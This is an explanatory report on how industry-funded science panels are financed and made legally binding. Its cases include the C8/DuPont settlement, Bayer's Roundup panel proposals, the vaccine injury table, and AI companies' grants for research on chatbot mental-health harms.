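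HEI's best-known test came in the late 1990s, when the EPA was relying partly on Harvard's Six Cities study to set a new limit on fine particles in the air. The study had found a death rate about 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the cleanest. Industry, Congress and the EPA asked for a reanalysis, and the Harvard researchers gave HEI full access to their data. HEI's independent reanalysis confirmed the original conclusions, even though those conclusions supported a rule that many companies opposed.

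The Health Effects Institute's *Strategic Research Plan 2025–2030* (2025) still lists the EPA and the worldwide car industry as funders of the core programme. The EPA, the oil and gas industry and private foundations pay for a separate energy programme, while philanthropies and development agencies support the institute's work abroad. The core sponsors decide every five years whether to renew their funding. This leaves them some influence, because an institute that repeatedly angers a sponsor could lose half its core budget.

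After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, BP gave up that influence for ten years. It promised $500 million for independent research on the spill's effects, through what became the Gulf of Mexico Research Initiative. BP appointed half of a 20-member board of scientists, and an alliance of the five Gulf states appointed the other half. The board set the research themes and chose projects by competitive peer review. BP paid in instalments, but its contract with the states' alliance meant it could not stop paying because it disliked a result. Researchers did not need BP's permission to publish, and they had to make their data public. However, the initiative was an easier test than C8 because a separate government assessment determined the environmental damage BP had to pay for.

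| Programme | Who set the questions | Who held the money | Who could stop it | Who could publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council for Tobacco Research | Advisory board; company lawyers for special projects | The Council, funded by the companies | The companies | Most researchers, sometimes under pressure |
| Mobile phone programme | Carlo, with outside advice | An escrow account that CTIA filled in instalments | CTIA, by not paying | The researchers; Carlo also announced findings early |
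| Health Effects Institute | Research committee, after sponsors and others suggest topics | HEI | Either core sponsor, at the five-year renewal | The researchers; HEI publishes every result |
| Gulf of Mexico Research Initiative | Independent board | BP until each instalment, then the states' alliance | Nobody for ten years, unless BP broke its contract | The researchers |

### Which powers to keep apart

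The company may suggest questions, because it knows its product, but people outside the company should choose which ones to study. This is the safeguard the tobacco programme most clearly lacked, and peer review of individual studies would not have provided it.

The company should also put the full payment in escrow before the research begins, or sign an enforceable contract to pay it, because an unfunded escrow account doesn't protect researchers. The agreement should cover their legal costs as well, since a scientist who might have to pay for a lawyer has a reason to avoid unwelcome findings.

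A middleman can separate the payer from the researchers at little cost. When the cancer agency IARC coordinated a study of phones and brain tumours in at least 13 countries, phone companies paid through an international cancer charity. According to *Diagnostic radiological examinations and risk of intracranial tumours in adults*, the contracts guaranteed the scientists' independence, and the terms are public.

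Carlo's programme showed that independence from the company is not enough. Someone other than the director must be able to inspect the accounts and replace the director. Researchers should be free to publish without the sponsor's or director's consent, but the programme should announce findings only after a separate committee has reviewed them.

### What AI companies pay for now

In December 2025 OpenAI offered up to $2 million for research on AI and mental health (*Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health*, 2025). The company's own panel of researchers and experts chose from more than 1,000 applications. The grants ranged from $5,000 to $100,000, and OpenAI (2025) suggested nine topics, including how slang affects a model's safeguards and how a chatbot should talk to people who are grieving. The list did not include whether chatbots make suicide or delusions more common,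 although applicants could propose other subjects.

In an article published by UC Riverside (2025), academics called OpenAI's grant programme "grantwashing". The median project grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health in 2024 was $642,918, more than six times OpenAI's maximum. The academics' more serious complaint was that OpenAI was withholding records of how people use its products, which they said would help the research more than the money.

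OpenAI then offered larger grants, committing $5 million in September 2026 to research on users aged 13 to 17, with up to $1 million for each project (*Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development*, 2026). This programme does cover effects on teenagers' lives, and one selection criterion is whether a project can produce trustworthy findings even if they are unfavourable to AI companies. But OpenAI's internal experts and advisers choose the projects, may prefer research on ChatGPT and consider how well a proposal complements the company's own research. Recipients must report on their progress in early 2027, with early findings where appropriate, but do not have to publish anything. While defending lawsuits over teenagers, OpenAI could therefore learn of a harmful effect that the public might never hear about. The company also has a €500,000 fund for youth safety projects and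 research in Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, launched a $5 million grant programme in August 2026 with better terms for publication. It requires recipients to release their work as open source. *$5 Million to Test If AI Chatbots Fail Users in Crisis* (Vota, 2026) reports that Anthropic will not veto or delay findings, and that typical grants are $500,000 to $1.5 million. However, the money is for evaluations, which test how models respond in conversations, often with simulated users. An evaluation can show that a model handles a suicidal user badly, but not how many real users come to harm. Anthropic also decides who gets the money, and *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* gives its guidance on the work it wants.

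Anthropic has separately let outsiders study its usage data. In a pilot (Anthropic, 2026), three research groups designed their own studies of roughly 250,000 conversations each, though they saw only aggregated results. Their contracts let Anthropic review the work for accuracy, privacy, confidential information, and material that could help people misuse the model, but otherwise left them free to publish inconvenient findings. The accuracy review could still cause disputes if a study found serious harm. None of the projects was about suicide or delusions. Anthropic chose the groups and can decide whether to repeat the pilot.

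These grant programmes total less than $13 million, a little over a third of what the C8 panel's 12 studies cost. They may well produce useful research. But in each, the company sets the subject, picks the recipients and holds the money, so plaintiffs would have good reason not to accept the results as neutral.

### Four ways to pay for a panel on chatbots

An escrow account set up under a settlement is probably the quickest option. The company would deposit the full sum at the start, and an administrator whom both sides accept would release it to the panel. Any money left over should go to other research, because a company that expected to get it back would have a reason to obstruct expensive studies. The main drawbacks are that the company must first agree to settle, and that the money would probably pay only for research on its own products.

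A legislature could require every large chatbot company to pay a levy, perhaps in proportion to its number of users. Companies that nobody has sued would also have to pay, and none could stop paying in protest at a finding. But passing the law could take years, and a later government could cut the levy or divert the money.

HEI's matched public and industry funding gives each side some assurance that the other has not bought the findings. The public half should come from a science agency, not from a state that is suing one of the companies. Either funder could still leave when its agreement expires, so the agreements should be long and end at different times.

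An endowment is the most secure option but needs far more money at the start. A fund that spends 4% of its value each year would need $250 million to provide $10 million annually, while an escrow account could supply the same amount for five years with $50 million. An endowment would make sense for a standing panel that has to keep testing new models, but not for a panel convened to settle a single dispute.

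A levy looks best in the long run because it does not depend on any company's consent, but settlement money is more likely to come first because the lawsuits are already under way.

### Does industry money discredit the result?

Some critics think no such arrangement can work. Gary Ruskin, who runs the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, told the National Academies workshop that a partnership like HEI would be a "nonstarter" in the food and chemical industries. He said internal documents showed Coca-Cola and other food companies promoting partnerships with public bodies to control the debate and limit regulation. On this view, even honest research helps sponsors by making them look responsible and delaying action.

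Some fields manage without industry money. *Addressing the commercial determinants of mental health* judged all 35 tobacco reviews it examined to be free of links to the tobacco industry, but none of the 14 gambling reviews to be completely independent of the gambling industry. Several of the gambling reviews were funded by organisations that receive gambling proceeds, so passing money through an intermediary does not convince everyone that the research is independent.

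Ruskin's objection is strong against voluntary grants, which a company can design for its own purposes and stop when it likes. It is weaker when the company must pay and has no further say. DuPont's money paid for research that linked its chemical to six diseases, and HEI's reanalysis upheld a study that many companies had hoped to discredit. These results would be hard to explain if industry money always determined the findings, though they do not prove that either body was free of bias.

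Refusing company money can also weaken the evidence. Greenbaum told the workshop that public funding for environmental health research had fallen. A panel on chatbots that rejected company money without replacing it would have to rely on fewer and smaller studies. Under an agreement like the C8 settlement, which treated weak evidence as "no link", that would help the company.

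## What can make a panel's finding binding, and on whom?

A panel's finding has no legal force on its own. The parties to a dispute can agree in a contract to accept it. A court can approve a class settlement that extends the agreement to people who didn't help negotiate it. A legislature can also write the finding, or its effects, into law.

A contract is the simplest way to make a panel's finding binding, but it binds only those who sign it. If OpenAI and the plaintiffs in the twelve coordinated California cases agreed to accept a panel's finding on chatbots and suicide, the states that have sued the company and families who file later claims could still dispute it.

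A class settlement can bind people beyond those who sign it. In a class action, a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in a similar position. Once a judge has approved their settlement as fair, it generally binds every class member who has not opted out, including people who never heard of the case. DuPont's settlement could therefore bind some 80,000 of its neighbours. Bayer later tried to do the same with a much larger group.

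### Bayer's binding panel

When the German chemical company Bayer bought Monsanto in 2018, it took on a growing number of lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup. Users alleged that Roundup's active ingredient, glyphosate, had given them non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a group of cancers that start in white blood cells. In June 2020 Bayer agreed to pay around $10 billion to settle about three-quarters of the pending cases, according to CHEManager's *Bayer Backs Away from Roundup Science Panel* (2020). The settlement did not cover people who might sue later, and Monsanto was still selling Roundup.

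For these future claims, Bayer proposed a class settlement built around a science panel. The class consisted of Roundup users who had not yet sued, whether or not they had lymphoma. *Motion for Preliminary Approval of Class Settlement* (Lieff, Cabraser and colleagues, 2020), filed on behalf of the class, set out the terms. Five scientists would have four years to decide whether it was more likely than not that applying Roundup can cause lymphoma in humans. If so, they would also set the lifetime daily dose above which it could. They would rely only on existing research.

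The panel's answer would have bound both Monsanto and the class in every later case. A "no" would have ended the class members' lymphoma claims. A "yes" with a high exposure threshold might have ended most home gardeners' claims too, since anyone exposed to less would presumably have lost. Proving a dose would also have been harder than for C8. Glyphosate leaves the body within days, so a blood or urine test taken after a diagnosis is a poor measure of exposure years earlier.

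Class members could not sue while the panel worked, but the time limits for suing would be paused. They would permanently give up medical monitoring claims and punitive damages, which are extra sums meant to punish a defendant. In return, Monsanto would pay $1.1 billion, mostly for grants to class members who had lymphoma and low incomes. The class's lawyers argued that a panel would keep outcomes from depending on "the luck of the jury pool". In a statement carried by No-Till Farmer's *Bayer Announces Agreements to Resolve Legacy Monsanto Litigation*, Bayer said the plan would take the decision "out of the jury trial setting".

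### Judge Chhabria's objections

The plan needed approval from Vince Chhabria, the federal judge in San Francisco who oversaw the Roundup litigation. On 6 July 2020, before the plan's opponents had filed their briefs, he wrote in *Pretrial Order No. 214* that he was inclined to refuse it (Chhabria, 2020).

He doubted that moving the question of general causation from judges and juries to scientists was constitutional, even with both sides' consent. He also could not see what the class would gain by trading jury trials for a panel, since juries had been finding for Roundup users and awarding large sums.

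Chhabria also worried that the science might change. Suppose the panel decided in 2023 that Roundup does not cause cancer, a reliable study in 2028 strongly undermined that conclusion, and a user fell ill in 2030. The 2023 conclusion would still bind the user, who had not opted out in 2020. Finally, Chhabria doubted that most class members would get a real chance to opt out, because migrant farmworkers and people who work part time for small gardening businesses are harder to find and notify than former professional American football players.

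The objection about what the class would gain was more about bargaining power than about panels. Under class action rules, a judge must ask whether a settlement is fair to the class, not whether it would produce the right answer. Roundup users were winning at trial, so, like the winning side in Mazur's science courts, they had little reason to want a panel, even if the juries were wrong. Letting the panel reopen its finding when important new evidence appears would partly address the concern about changing science, but the company would lose some of the finality it is paying for. The problem of notice is harder to fix, because no advertisement can make healthy people study a complicated agreement about a disease they may never get.

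The lawyers withdrew the plan two days later, as Genetic Literacy Project's *Deal to limit future glyphosate suits against Bayer collapsing* (2020) reported. Chhabria therefore never ruled on whether a binding panel would be constitutional.

### The advisory version

In February 2021 Bayer proposed a new plan worth up to $2 billion, which included a panel. The panel's findings would not bind anyone, but Bayer said they could be used as evidence.

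Post and Engstrom (2021), in *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Motion for Preliminary Approval*, argued that the new panel was advisory in name only. Under the February draft, its findings would count as agreed facts at trial. Neither side could contradict the findings or tell jurors they were free to disregard them, yet both could still "contest the result". Post and Engstrom expected this to confuse jurors and thought the confusion would hurt the plaintiffs, who have the burden of proof. They represented two law firms that objected to the deal, so they were not neutral, but the clauses they quoted are hard to reconcile.

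Chhabria rejected the lawyers' revised plan on 26 May 2021. *Pretrial Order No. 235* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2021) calls it "clearly unreasonable" for users who did not have lymphoma. The compensation fund would last about four years, but experts on both sides had testified that the disease typically takes 10 or 15 years to develop after exposure. Most users who fell ill would therefore find the fund closed, and they would also have lost the right to punitive damages.

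The panel, now with seven members, was another drawback for class members, who had to agree in advance that juries could hear its opinion. Chhabria thought this seemed a small concession if the panel was fair. But Monsanto's experts had lost to the plaintiffs' experts in three trials, and a court-approved panel might undercut the plaintiffs' experts. That could reduce the users' chances at trial and the size of any settlement, so even an advisory finding can affect a good deal of money.

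### The 2026 settlement has no panel

Monsanto and a new group of plaintiffs filed another class settlement in a Missouri state court in February 2026. Their *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2026) does not provide for a science panel, and Monsanto admits nothing about general causation. By then juries had reached 24 verdicts, 11 for plaintiffs and 13 for Monsanto.

Bayer, Monsanto's parent, will pay up to $7.25 billion over as many as 21 years. Average payments range from $10,000 to $165,000, depending on how people used Roundup, their age at diagnosis and the severity of their illness (Lieb, 2026, *Court approves $7.25 billion settlement with Bayer*). Like the 2021 plan, the settlement covers people who are not yet ill, but it treats them better. Those who fall ill later can refuse the payment they are offered and sue, though not for punitive damages. Anyone still without lymphoma at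 the sixteenth annual payment is released from the agreement.

The plaintiffs' position had also weakened. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that users could not sue in state courts over Monsanto's failure to warn them about cancer. Some people who had opted out then asked to rejoin, according to Bayer's *Roundup™ Litigation* (2026). Judge Timothy Boyer approved the settlement on 20 November 2026, although an appeal is still possible. The lawyer Gerson Smoger objected that the settlement restricted future claimants for decades while leaving the product on the market.

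### Why the C8 bargain held

| Settlement | Who was in the class | What the panel could use | What the class gave up | What the company gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C8 | Residents who had drunk the water for at least a year, ill or healthy | New studies and published research | All injury claims over diseases the panel did not link to C8 | The right to contest general causation for linked diseases |
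| Roundup, 2020 | Users who had not sued, ill or healthy | Existing research | Punitive damages and monitoring; all lymphoma claims if the panel said no | $1.1 billion; the right to contest general causation if the panel said yes |
| Roundup, 2021 | Users who had not sued or hired a lawyer, ill or healthy | Existing research | Punitive damages; the right to keep the panel's opinion from a jury | Up to $2 billion; the right to keep the panel's opinion from a jury |
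| Roundup, 2026 | Users, ill or healthy, including many who had sued | No panel | Punitive damages, and other claims unless they leave the scheme | Up to $7.25 billion; nothing on causation |

Chhabria's worry that the science could change also applies to C8, since residents cannot revive a claim over a disease the panel did not link to the chemical, however strong the evidence becomes.

Other features made the C8 bargain easier to defend. Nobody had won a trial over C8 when the residents agreed to the bargain, so they were not giving up a winning position. They kept the right to seek punitive damages for linked diseases. The lawyers could identify them by their water supply, and so many joined the health survey that a large share of the class must have known about the case. The panel also produced evidence that the residents could not have afforded to produce themselves, whereas the Roundup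 panels would have reviewed only studies that both sides' experts had already read.

A class of chatbot users would fall somewhere between the two. A company can notify its account holders directly, which Monsanto could not do with people who had bought its weedkiller. But many users are children, some share accounts, and few would expect to need a lawyer.

### Hardwick v. 3M: asking a court to order a panel

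DuPont and Bayer both agreed to a panel. Kevin Hardwick, a firefighter, tried to get one without the defendants' consent. He sued 3M, DuPont and eight other companies over PFAS, a large family of long-lasting chemicals that includes C8. Hardwick was not ill. He had five of the chemicals in his blood and wanted the court to make the companies pay for a science panel and medical monitoring, according to MG+M's *Recent Sixth Circuit Decision May Define the Landscape of PFAS Litigation*.

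The plaintiff in the Hardwick PFAS case proposed a class of nearly everyone in the United States. In March 2022 a federal judge in Ohio certified a smaller class, limited to that state. The American College of Environmental Lawyers puts it at about 11.8 million people, roughly Ohio's whole population. The companies appealed, arguing that the case would turn the court into something like a regulator, according to National Law Review's *Hardwick PFAS Case*.

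The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, agreed that September to hear the appeal and already sounded doubtful about the remedy, which it said "sits uneasily with traditional constraints on the equity power" (quoted in Rizzuto, 2023). The equity power is a court's power to order something other than damages. The court expected the panel to cost tens of millions of dollars and the monitoring tens of billions.

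On 27 November 2023 the appeals court ended the case on a narrower ground, that Hardwick lacked standing. To sue in federal court, a plaintiff must show, among other things, that the injury is traceable to the defendant. Thousands of companies have made thousands of PFAS compounds, and Hardwick had not explained how each defendant's chemicals had plausibly reached his blood. "Seldom is so ambitious a case filed on so slight a basis," the judges wrote, as quoted in the American Bar Association's *Sixth Circuit Vacates District Court's Class Certification*. They did not decide whether so varied a group could form a class, as Washington Legal Foundation (2024) points out, or whether a court may impose a panel on unwilling companies.

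Tracing would be easier with chatbots, because account records usually show which company's product a person used. But the court's doubts about the remedy would remain, so a plaintiff who wants a binding panel would probably need the company's agreement or a statute.

### The vaccine injury table

Congress wrote scientific judgements about causation into law in the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. Lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine had driven some manufacturers out of the market, and the Act moved most claims into a compensation scheme. Injured people file a claim against the health secretary in the US Court of Federal Claims, where officials called special masters decide it without a jury. A vaccine tax funds the scheme, at 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine protects against.

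The scheme uses a table of vaccines, injuries and time limits. For example, it covers anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction) that begins within four hours of a tetanus vaccine. As with Agent Orange, the law presumes causation if a person's injury matches the table, and the government must pay unless it shows that something else more likely than not caused the injury. People whose injuries are not on the table can still claim, but they must prove causation themselves.

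The presumption binds only the government. Claimants can reject the result and sue the manufacturer, although the Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that they cannot sue over a vaccine's design. Neither the table nor the special master's findings are admissible in such a suit, so manufacturers could accept a generous table without new entries counting against them in court.

The government uses scientific reviews to revise the table but is not bound by them. The Act ordered the Institute of Medicine to review the evidence, and in 1995 the government used its findings to remove seizure disorders after whooping cough vaccines and add chronic arthritis after rubella vaccines. A 2011 review of 158 pairs of vaccines and possible harms found convincing evidence of causation for 14, weaker evidence of it for four, evidence against it for five and too little evidence to judge the other 135. One of those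 135 was Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after seasonal flu vaccines. The government still added it to the table in 2017, because it preferred compensating some people wrongly to making every such claimant prove their case.

A minister who distrusts the science can also use that discretion. In July 2025 Health Secretary Kennedy called the scheme broken and promised to fix it. A bill introduced in the House of Representatives that month, the End the Vaccine Carveout Act, would let people sue manufacturers directly. Kennedy can propose changes to the table himself, but the existing Act requires him to consult an advisory commission for at least 90 days and the public for at least 180. This is stronger protection than the vaccine advisory committee had when he replaced its members within days, but it can only delay a determined secretary.

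### What the US Constitution allows

The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in federal lawsuits of the kind English common law courts used to hear, which include most claims for damages. It does not apply in state courts, where most of the cases against OpenAI are, but nearly every state constitution has a similar guarantee. People often waive the right by agreeing to arbitration or by accepting certain facts before a trial. A contract to accept a panel's finding therefore raises few constitutional problems if adults with lawyers sign it.

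Silence is a much weaker form of consent. In *Phillips Petroleum v. Shutts* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a judgment on damages can bind absent class members only if they had notice, adequate representation and a chance to opt out. In *Amchem Products v. Windsor* (1997), it rejected a settlement for people exposed to asbestos, partly because the same representatives had acted for sick people, who wanted large payments at once, and healthy people, who needed a fund that would last. The Court also doubted that notice could ever be good enough for people who might not know they had been exposed. Chhabria raised similar objections.

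Post and Engstrom added that courts normally let a finding bind someone in a later case only if that person, or someone representing them, had a full and fair opportunity to contest it. The 2021 panel would have worked in private, and its members would have faced one day of questions under oath. A panel that published its evidence and answered both sides' criticisms before deciding would have a better claim to bind people who did not take part.

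The right to a jury also limits how far a statute can make a panel's findings binding. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Securities and Exchange Commission had fined a fund manager for fraud after a hearing before its own judge. The Supreme Court held that he was entitled to a jury because the fine was meant to punish and the charge resembled an ordinary fraud claim. The Court kept an exception for "public rights", a loosely defined group of matters that includes government benefits.

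The vaccine scheme fits that exception fairly well, because claimants seek money from a government fund. A federal law that made a panel's finding conclusive against a chatbot company in a suit for damages or penalties would be much more open to challenge. *Jarkesy* concerned an agency's judge, not a panel of scientists, so it is unclear how far its reasoning extends.

One safer option for Congress is a presumption that the company can rebut. In *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld a law that made coal companies compensate miners with black lung disease. The law presumed that a miner with the disease and at least ten years in the mines had contracted it there, unless the company showed otherwise. Such a presumption shifts the burden of proof to the company but leaves the final decision to whoever hears the case.

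### Can a panel make a jury trial fairer?

*Outsourcing the Jury* (Young, 2016) argues that the C8 panel preserved most of what people value in a jury and improved on some of it. Lawyers for both sides had to agree on the members, as in jury selection, except that each side had a veto. The scientists had years to study the question, while a jury would have had weeks. Removing general causation from the trial also shortens it. Young cites a survey in which 40% of jurors in long civil trials said their attention occasionally wandered, compared with 24% in short ones. The jury still decides whether the company behaved badly, whether it harmed this plaintiff and how much it should pay.

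Young also valued consistency, since C8 either can cause kidney cancer or cannot, whoever is suing. Consistency is appealing, but it does not by itself reduce the average number of mistakes. Suppose 100 plaintiffs have cases that depend on the same question, and a jury answers it correctly 80% of the time. Separate juries would get about 20 cases wrong. An equally accurate panel would get either all 100 right or all 100 wrong, and over many such disputes it would also average 20 wrong. A panel therefore has to be more accurate than a jury to reduce mistakes. It probably is when it has time, data and expertise, but when it is wrong, every case that depends on its answer is decided wrongly.

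Young considered the lack of an appeal the main weakness of the C8 panel, because residents whose diseases the panel did not link to C8 had nowhere to take a complaint about the science. Young suggested that future panels add a stage of scientific review. A second group of scientists could check the methods before a finding became final. This would cost little compared with the studies, and would make it easier to justify binding people who never chose the panel.

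### Countries without civil juries

Much of this difficulty is specific to the United States. In Germany and France, professional judges decide the facts in civil cases, and courts routinely appoint their own experts. A science panel there would not displace a jury, though the judge could still reject its opinion. British Columbia, which is also suing OpenAI, has civil juries, but its court rules let a judge hear a case without one when the issues require scientific investigation that a jury could not conveniently make.

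A European panel could probably persuade a court more easily than an American one could, but a law that made its findings conclusive against manufacturers might conflict with EU law. In a 2017 case over a French claim that a hepatitis B vaccine had caused multiple sclerosis, the EU's Court of Justice held that judges may infer causation from circumstantial evidence even when medical research has not settled the question. But it also held that national rules cannot treat a fixed set of facts as automatic proof that a product caused an injury, because EU product liability law requires the injured person to prove causation.

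## How did courts treat panel findings in later lawsuits?

After the C8 panel finished its work, about 3,500 class members with linked diseases sued DuPont. In April 2013, at DuPont's request, the federal courts gathered the cases in Ohio before Judge Edmund Sargus. Each plaintiff had to belong to the class, have a linked disease and prove that C8 was a substantial contributing factor in their own illness. They also had to show that DuPont was at fault, usually through negligence. But they did not have to prove that C8 could cause the disease, because DuPont had promised not to contest general causation. The two sides spent years arguing about what that promise covered.

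### Could DuPont argue that a dose was too low?

DuPont said the panel had found links in the class as a whole, not in every member. The panel's reports showed that risk varied with exposure, and DuPont argued that some of the data showed a material increase in risk only at very high blood levels of C8. People who had drunk water barely above the class threshold of 0.05 parts per billion might therefore have absorbed too little to cause cancer. DuPont wanted each plaintiff to prove that their dose was high enough.

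Sargus rejected the argument in December 2014 and again in July 2015, in orders listed in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Ohio's *Select Orders by Classification*. He held that the promise covered every class member with a linked disease, whatever their dose. He also excluded the opinions of defence experts who would not accept C8 as even a possible cause of a plaintiff's illness. At a later trial, DuPont's lawyer tried to use the panel's report to show that risk increased with dose. "Either general causation is at issue or it isn't," Sargus replied, in an exchange quoted by the court. He thought the report might be slightly relevant to specific causation but would unfairly undermine a finding DuPont had agreed to accept.

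A federal appeals court later gave a good reason for reading the promise this way. Residents whose disease the panel had not linked to C8 could not sue, even if they had drunk far more of it than their neighbours. It would therefore be odd to reject a claim from someone with a linked disease because they had drunk only a little.

That reading of the contract is persuasive, but it fits the science less well. The panel's evidence that kidney cancer was more common among the most exposed residents is of little use for judging the risk to people near the threshold. Jurors in two trials asked to see the panel's report, and Sargus refused both times. In the second trial, the jury told him that one juror would not accept as fact that the panel had linked water at 0.05 parts per billion to testicular cancer.

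Dose could still matter to specific causation. Judge Alice Batchelder of the appeals court pointed out that DuPont could have argued that a low dose made C8 an unlikely cause of a particular person's cancer. DuPont could not argue that the dose was incapable of causing cancer, and she agreed that its experts had tried to do that. The distinction is sound, but a jury may find it hard to follow.

The plaintiffs' doctors established specific causation mainly through differential diagnosis, in which they listed the possible causes of a patient's illness and ruled out as many as they could. Robert Bahnson, a urologist who testified for several plaintiffs, accepted that most testicular cancers have no known cause. In Kenneth Vigneron's case, he ruled out the known alternatives and concluded that C8 was responsible. DuPont called this circular, and it had a point, because an unknown cause could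 still have been responsible. Sargus let Bahnson testify, partly because the settlement required everyone to treat C8 as a possible cause. The panel's finding therefore helped the plaintiffs prove specific causation too.

### The verdicts and the 2017 settlement

The parties chose six cases for bellwether trials, test trials that help both sides judge what similar cases are worth. Only two of the six reached a jury. DuPont had picked Carla Bartlett's case, which was tried first, and the plaintiffs had picked David Freeman's, which was tried second. The plaintiffs also chose Vigneron's, the first non-bellwether case to go to trial. His punitive damages, reported in LIDs' *Leach v. E.I. du Pont de Nemours & Co. & Related Cases*, were by far the largest of the three.

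| Plaintiff | Disease | Year of trial | Compensation | Punitive damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartlett | Kidney cancer | 2015 | $1.6 million | None |
| Freeman | Testicular cancer | 2016 | $5.1 million | $500,000 |
| Vigneron | Testicular cancer | 2016–17 | $2 million | $10.5 million |
| Travis Abbott | Testicular cancer | 2020 | $40 million | None |
| Swartz | Kidney cancer | 2020 | No verdict | No verdict |

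Sargus planned to hold 40 cancer trials a year starting in the spring of 2017. Pittman (2016), whose law firm represented plaintiffs, counted 3,552 pending cases, including 250 to 300 involving cancer. At that rate, the cancer cases alone would have taken more than six years.

In February 2017, a month after Vigneron's punitive award, DuPont and its spinoff Chemours settled about 3,550 claims for $670.7 million, an average of about $189,000 per claim. The amounts varied by disease. LIDs reports an expected payment of around $1.5 million for each plaintiff with cancer. If that figure was right, the other plaintiffs were left with roughly $70,000 to $90,000 each.

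DuPont also withdrew its appeal in Bartlett's case, where it had argued that the ruling on dose took away "the heart of a critical defense". The parties settled before any appeals court ruled on the promise.

### How three verdicts bound DuPont in Abbott's case

The 2017 settlement did not cover class members who sued later. Travis Abbott grew up in Pomeroy, Ohio, and drank contaminated water for about 20 years. He lost one testicle to cancer in 1994, at age 16, and the other in 2015. He and his wife, Julie, sued DuPont in November 2017.

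In November 2019 Sargus ruled that DuPont could no longer dispute that it had been negligent towards class members such as Abbott. He relied on collateral estoppel, a doctrine that stops someone from relitigating an issue they have already lost. Traditionally it applied only between the same two parties. In *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), the Supreme Court let new plaintiffs use it against a defendant who had lost to someone else, unless that would be unfair, as it could be if earlier verdicts conflict, for example, or if the defendant had little reason to fight the first case.

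This went well beyond the settlement, in which DuPont had agreed to accept the panel's findings about what C8 could do but not a jury's findings about its own conduct. The jury at Abbott's trial had to decide only whether C8 caused his cancers and how much he should receive, not whether DuPont owed him a duty of care, had breached it or should have foreseen the harm.

DuPont also had little evidence on causation. Sargus had barred its main expert from saying that something else was more likely the cause, because the expert would not accept C8 as a possibility. Other witnesses could still tell the jury that most testicular cancers have no known cause. The jury awarded Abbott $40 million and his wife $10 million, though an Ohio limit on damages reduced her award to $250,000. The same jury could not agree on the claims of another couple, the Swartzes, so jurors evidently did not treat the panel's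 finding as proof of every case.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit upheld the result on 5 December 2022 in *Travis Abbott v. E. I. du Pont de Nemours & Co*. All three judges agreed that Sargus had properly excluded DuPont's evidence on dose, but they split two to one on collateral estoppel. The majority thought the negligence question was about DuPont's conduct towards the whole community, which did not change from one plaintiff to the next. DuPont had chosen Bartlett's case itself, had every reason to defend it and had lost all three trials. Bartlett and Abbott had also drunk water from the same district for about ten years that overlapped.

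Batchelder dissented because she thought a court had to check that the early plaintiffs were representative before using their verdicts against DuPont in thousands of other cases. Sargus had told the parties that the test trials would not be binding, and had later told the plaintiffs to put one of the most severely affected people first. Freeman and Vigneron drank from wells about 1,500 feet from the plant, while Abbott's water came from wells 14 to 56 miles from the source. The juries had also returned general verdicts, which didn't show what they thought DuPont had done wrong. She warned that defendants would stop agreeing to informational trials if the results could become binding afterwards.

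Her worry about the small number of trials seems right. Even if juries found DuPont negligent in only 60% of such cases, it would lose three trials in a row about 22% of the time. Three losses therefore do not show that juries would nearly always find against it. The panel's findings had a much firmer basis, since the panel had spent seven years on 12 studies.

Collateral estoppel is also one-sided. If DuPont had won the first three trials, Abbott could still have sued, because he took no part in them. The C8 settlement, by contrast, bound both the residents and DuPont to the panel's findings.

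The Supreme Court refused to hear DuPont's appeal on 20 November 2023. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, writing that this use of earlier verdicts "raises serious due process concerns" (quoted in Lexis Legal News, *Supreme Court, Amid Dissent, Refuses To Hear DuPont's Appeal*, 2023). Justice Brett Kavanaugh would also have taken the case (Washington Legal Foundation, *E.I. du Pont de Nemours & Co. v. Abbott*, 2023). Chernack (2023), a partner at the law firm Hollingsworth, thought Thomas overstated parts of his argument but that the risks to defendants were very real. A refusal to hear a case sets no precedent, so other appeals courts can still side with Batchelder.

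DuPont argued that Abbott had sued too late. Ohio gives people two years to sue after they learn, or should have learned, that a chemical caused their injury. DuPont said newspapers had covered the panel's finding on testicular cancer so widely that Abbott should have known about the link years earlier. The majority held that DuPont had not shown that he ever saw or heard the news. Batchelder would have let a jury decide that point for Abbott's first cancer.

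### What the findings were worth outside the class

DuPont's promise protected only members of the class. Anyone else who blamed C8 for an illness had to prove general causation in the ordinary way, using the panel's studies as evidence that the other side could challenge.

The largest group of such cases concerns water contaminated near airports and military bases by firefighting foam made with C8 and other PFAS. A federal court in South Carolina has handled these lawsuits since 2018. Many of the defendants, including 3M, were never part of the C8 settlement, but the panel's work still seems to have influenced which claims came first. The first group of injury cases the court considered for trial involved kidney cancer, testicular cancer, thyroid disease and ulcerative colitis, all on the panel's list. We can learn less about the panel's influence from the biggest settlements, because they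 pay water suppliers for testing and filtering. 3M alone agreed in 2023 to pay at least $10.3 billion for that purpose.

Regulators could use the panel's studies without accepting its verdicts. In 2024 the EPA limited C8 in drinking water to 4 parts per trillion, while the threshold for joining the C8 class had been 50. The EPA based its estimate of a safe dose on raised cholesterol, weaker responses to vaccines and lower birth weight. The panel had linked C8 to high cholesterol, but it had found no probable link to low birth weight or common infections, which ended the residents' claims over those conditions.

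### Has later research confirmed the six links?

In 2020, the panel's three members and several colleagues published a review of newer research on C8. The National Academies reviewed the health effects of PFAS in 2022, using the same categories as its reports on Agent Orange. The cancer agency IARC assessed C8 in 2023.

| Disease | National Academies, on PFAS as a group | Other later assessments |
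|---|---|---|
| High cholesterol | Sufficient evidence | Panel members: consistent evidence, though not for heart disease |
| Kidney cancer | Sufficient evidence | IARC: limited human evidence; Boston and colleagues reject the link |
| Testicular cancer | Limited or suggestive | IARC: limited human evidence |
| Thyroid disease | Limited or suggestive | Panel members: suggestive but uneven |
| Ulcerative colitis | Limited or suggestive | Panel members: evidence of an association |
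| High blood pressure in pregnancy | Limited or suggestive | Studies disagree |

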